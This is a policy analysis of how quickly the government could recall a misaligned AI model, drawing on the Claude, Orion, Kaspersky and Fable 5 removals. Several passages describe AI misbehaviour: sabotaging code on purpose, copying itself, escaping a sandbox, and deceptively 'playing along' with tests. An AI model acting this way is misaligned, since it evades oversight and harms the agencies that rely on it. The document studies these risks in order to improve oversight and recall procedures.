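| DeepSeek, 2026 | Supply-chain exclusion and removal order | Chinese access to data, possible malware | None | Unknown | None | None published | Not covered |
| Claude in civilian agencies, 2026 | Presidential instruction | Contract dispute | None or six months, depending on the reading | One working day for accounts at several departments | None | Agencies' announcements | See next row |
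| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Presidential instruction and supply-chain risk designation | Contract dispute | 181 days, later 214 | Reported over by day 220 | About 90% on day 195 | Officials' statements | Covered, and slow to change |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Jailbreak | None | 4 hours 38 minutes | All customers, according to Anthropic | One user's automated test | Parts of the NSA lost access about a week later |

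The times are only roughly comparable because the Kaspersky figure runs until the last agency had reported, while the civilian figure for Claude runs only until departments closed their own accounts. The 90% figure is one official's rough estimate.

### Finding every use

The inventories of AI uses that civilian agencies publish are the closest thing the government has to a record of where it uses each AI model. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, FedScoop found it in the inventories of the Commerce Department, where staff used it to write analytical reports, and Idaho National Laboratory, which was testing it for coding. Customs and Border Protection listed Anthropic as one of several suppliers behind a service that summarised documents. An official handling a recall would know from that entry to contact Customs, but not which documents went to Claude or whether the service could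 run without it.

These inventories don't cover national security uses. But in June 2026 the White House gave two oversight bodies until 3 September to write a policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy could lead to a classified inventory of models, which would help a great deal in a recall if agencies kept it up to date.

Agencies have a poor record of keeping track of their suppliers. In December 2020, the month of the Orion order, GAO reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted basic practices for managing the risks in their technology supply chains, and it made 145 recommendations. By the following May, six agencies had sent updates on them, and none had finished. The agencies may well have improved since.

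A hosted model is in one way easier to trace than Kaspersky's embedded code, because the developer and its cloud partners bill for use of the model and so know which accounts send requests to it. A recall could start from their customer lists instead of waiting for each agency to search.

Buyers can also prepare for a sudden shut-off. After the June shut-off, Forrester's *Total Recall* advised companies to record which models each supplier's tools contain and whether the supplier has tested a fallback. It warned that a developer might be legally barred from giving notice.

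### Having a replacement ready

When the removal order came, the Pentagon had no second model on its classified networks. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on those networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The Pentagon took 132 days after announcing its agreements to reach the 90% mark. The next removal should go faster, because engineers have now installed several models and staff are learning to use them. Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) that access to several models helps users learn and protects against dependence on one supplier.

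But using several suppliers protects better against a contract dispute than against misalignment, because models can share faults. Falling back on Claude Opus 4.8 in June was reasonable because the problem was in one newer model's safeguards. If the problem had come from how Anthropic trained its models, Opus 4.8 might have had it too.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for withdrawing AI models after release, suggests that a developer might have to pull previous versions as well if it isn't clear that going back to one would solve the problem. A rival's model could have the same fault if its developer used similar training methods or trained it on the recalled model's answers. Someone would have to test any replacement for the fault that caused the recall before relying on it.

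The last resort is to work without AI, which gets harder the longer people use it. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific work, after three days, before many other systems depended on them. Fable 5 was also withdrawn before many other systems depended on it.

### Copies and derived models

Disconnecting Orion didn't remove the intruders who had used it. A misaligned model with network access could also leave problems behind by creating accounts, hiding flaws in software it was writing, or copying itself to another machine. Switching the model off would then be easier than the clean-up, which could take months, as it did after Orion.

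OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after it got around its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*. A chatbot that only drafts emails has far fewer opportunities to get around its limits, so investigators could start with the places where the recalled model ran programs or used other systems on its own.

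Agencies recalling a model would also have to find its customised versions. NSPM-11, the presidential memo of June 2026, allows national security agencies to customise commercial models and directs them to share the results where possible. It also gave officials 120 days to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" that users on several separate secure networks could reach. Both policies could save money and spread useful tools, but they would also spread any fault in the original model. If an exchange recorded every download, investigators would at least have a list of copies, which nobody had for Kaspersky.

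O'Brien and colleagues left openly published models out of their plan, because they considered the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them.

### Proving that the model is gone

For a hosted model, the government could get better evidence of removal than it had for Kaspersky or Orion. The developer and the cloud company could show that requests to the model had fallen to zero, and an auditor could compare their logs. Agencies would not need to know where they had used the model.

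The logs would not cover a copy on a closed network or a contractor's own machine. For those copies, investigators would again have to rely on inventories, searches and sworn statements. They could also test products directly, as the IRS auditors did when they checked whether phones could open TikTok's website. But a product's answers might not reveal which model it uses, especially if someone had retrained the model.

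To put a corrected model back into service, the developer also has to show that the fault is gone. With Orion, the National Security Agency could look for a known piece of malicious code, but a misaligned model contains nothing so easy to identify. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a deceptive model might recognise a test and "play along" until it was over.

OpenAI restored staff access to its paused model weeks later. The literature review in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* found no numerical standard, or even a solid framework, for deciding when a developer may resume using a model after a pause. The closest proposal it found sets a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, but doesn't define which precautions are good enough. Without a standard, a recall might end because customers were impatient.

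### Whether the reason justifies a phase-out

Officials could tolerate a six-month phase-out for Claude because they objected to its supplier's terms and did not suspect the model of sabotage. The phase-out is therefore a poor precedent for a serious case of misalignment. But O'Brien and colleagues noted that suddenly losing a model could cause deaths or serious economic harm in some industries.

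They proposed five kinds of response, which a developer could combine:

- block particular users
- limit how often people can use the model
- remove some of its abilities or features
- forbid risky uses
- shut it down

The most useful partial measures for a misaligned model would probably be to stop it from setting its own goals, running programs or using other tools. Staff could keep using it to summarise documents for a few weeks, but they would immediately stop using any version that could change files or send messages.

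This compromise works only if investigators understand the fault. A model that gives commanders subtly bad advice about targets can do great harm without any tools. If nobody knows how far the problem extends, it would be safer to stop using the model for important work and accept the disruption.

### Would a real emergency go faster?

The slow removals may well have been slow because nobody needed them to be fast. Agencies disconnected Orion within days because they could see that it was dangerous, and several civilian departments closed their Claude accounts just as quickly. The Pentagon, by contrast, had six months and used them, and the Air Force took seven weeks of that time to issue its own short order. In an emergency, officials could have skipped much of the waiting.

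That is probably right about the paperwork, but the fast cases were also easier. Agencies could go without Orion for more than three weeks, and many civilian workers could switch to another chatbot. The Pentagon would still have had to do its engineering work under a tighter deadline.

The pessimistic argument is that a recall notice may not get a much better response than the government's orders to remove products it said it distrusted. The government has never published a count of the Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The Pentagon moved its deadline for Claude by 33 days, and it used the model in a war after calling the model's supplier a security risk.

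Few of the people using Claude thought it was dangerous, which is a strong reason to think they would behave differently in a recall over misalignment, provided they believed the warning. But the evidence of misalignment might consist of test results about a product that seems to work well every day, and experts could dispute those results as they disputed the June jailbreak. Users who doubted the warning might be slow to comply, as some military users were with Claude.

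The speed of a recall would therefore depend heavily on what evidence officials could show the people carrying it out. A short public demonstration of the fault might speed up a recall more than a stronger legal power would. If the evidence were classified, contractors and civilian staff might have to trust the warning without seeing the evidence.

### A recall from day 0

Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes puts hidden errors into code on purpose. The developer issues a recall notice on day 0. Civilian staff use the model through a cloud service, and a contractor has built a retrained copy into its own product. The military runs another copy on a classified network that the developer can't reach.

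The table applies times from the earlier cases to each of these. The quick column shows the time if the government removes most of the administrative delay, and the slow column shows the time if it repeats the delays of 2026.

| Step | Quick | Slow | Where the times come from | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud company end hosted access | 5 hours | 9 hours | The June shut-off, counted from the letter or from the first reported call | Both companies cooperate or obey a legal order |
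| Civilian agencies report their use | Under 1 day | Day 3 | Orion's reporting deadline and the 72-hour figure | Agencies know where they use the model |
| Contractor reports its copies | Day 23 | Day 155 | The Air Force laboratory gave 23 days to report, but sent its notice on day 132 | The contractor can trace every retrained version |
| Contractor removes its copies | Day 54 | Day 186 | The laboratory gave 54 days from the same notice | The contractor meets the deadline, which nobody has shown happened in 2026 |
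| Military moves most work to other models | Not needed first | Day 195 | The Pentagon's estimate of about 90% | The network needs as much rebuilding as in 2026 |
| Military stops using the model | Day 3 | Day 220 | Orion for the quick case, and the reported end of Claude's use for the slow one | In the quick case, commanders accept losing the model before a replacement is ready |

The quick military figure is the least reliable, because it is based on how long civilian agencies took to disconnect a much simpler tool. The slow figure may be too long now that the Pentagon has other models installed, but it could be too short if the retrained copy had spread to other secure networks.

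In a slow recall, office workers would lose the model first, and the military would keep it longest on the network where its errors could do the most damage. Outsiders would also be least able to check what was happening on that network.

These delays matter more for software that acts on its own. If a copy of the model took one action a minute, it would take 278 actions during the 4 hours and 38 minutes of the June shut-off, and 316,800 by day 220. Most might be harmless, but nobody could review them all by hand.

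*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that people and monitoring systems should be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than an AI system can carry it out. A recall can't meet that standard, so limits on what the model may do have to be in place before anyone finds a fault.

The timetable also starts when the developer issues its notice, so it leaves out the time needed to detect the misalignment, check the evidence and persuade the government, which could be the longest stage.

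Investigators would need to save evidence while everyone else was removing the model. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early proposal for organising the response, puts this first so that nobody settles on an explanation too soon. The developer should also keep a secured copy of the weights, because without one nobody could study the fault or test whether another model shared it.

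### What would shorten the slow stages

NSPM-11's push for several suppliers would make a recalled model easier to replace, but its policy against companies disabling military AI systems could delay a shut-off. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the policy as a ban on disabling these systems "without prior approval". Experts told Breaking Defense that the dispute with Anthropic had clearly shaped NSPM-11 (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026).

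The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* noted that a company could not withdraw a model from military use on its own, even for safety reasons. A developer that discovered on a Saturday night that its model was sabotaging code would have to find someone authorized to approve the shut-off.

Contracts could solve much of this problem. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government would have to implement the memo contract by contract. A clause could name an official who is always on call, set a time limit for a decision, and allow the developer to restrict the model's tools in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers agree on such measures with customers in advance.

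The memo defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures such as malfunctions and attacks. Its public instructions never use the term, although a classified annex may. The definition covers "performance degradation" and lost data, which are a poor match for a model that performs well while pursuing the wrong aim. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memo makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. The people who most need a model could therefore be the ones deciding whether to stop it.

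Developers have only some of the procedures a recall would need. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented ways to slow access after misuse, suspend a customer, retire a version with notice, and shut down the whole service in a catastrophe. It found that four companies offered part of this set. OpenAI, for example, announces model retirements in advance, which helps customers plan for an ordinary replacement but doesn't help with an immediate recall.

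For copies outside the developer's reach, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests three other ways to stop a model: shutting down the computers it runs on, cutting it off from the network, or cancelling its credentials. It also recommends against deploying a model in a way that makes an emergency shutdown unsafe. If an organisation finds it has become too dependent on a model to switch it off, the model should stop taking safety-relevant actions until that changes, a rule the Pentagon would have struggled to meet in February 2026.

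Practice would also help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for exercises and for tested instructions written separately for developers, users and regulators. The military could run an exercise on a classified network to measure how long a shutdown takes, rather than wait for a real fault. It could keep the result secret and still use it to set a realistic deadline.

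None of this settles who may order a recall, or on what evidence. After the June shut-off, Rozenshtein argued that the government had great power over advanced models but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Maldonado (2026) argued in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that Congress could supply those rules. A law could set a standard of evidence and give the developer a quick appeal without delaying an urgent order.

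Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power the government should have, and only Anthropic's proposal would give it a power resembling recall. Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Under the company's proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

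China already requires providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes these rules as a foundation for emergency planning. In a recall, officials could use such a register to identify which company to call, but they would still need to find the customers and contractors who held copies.
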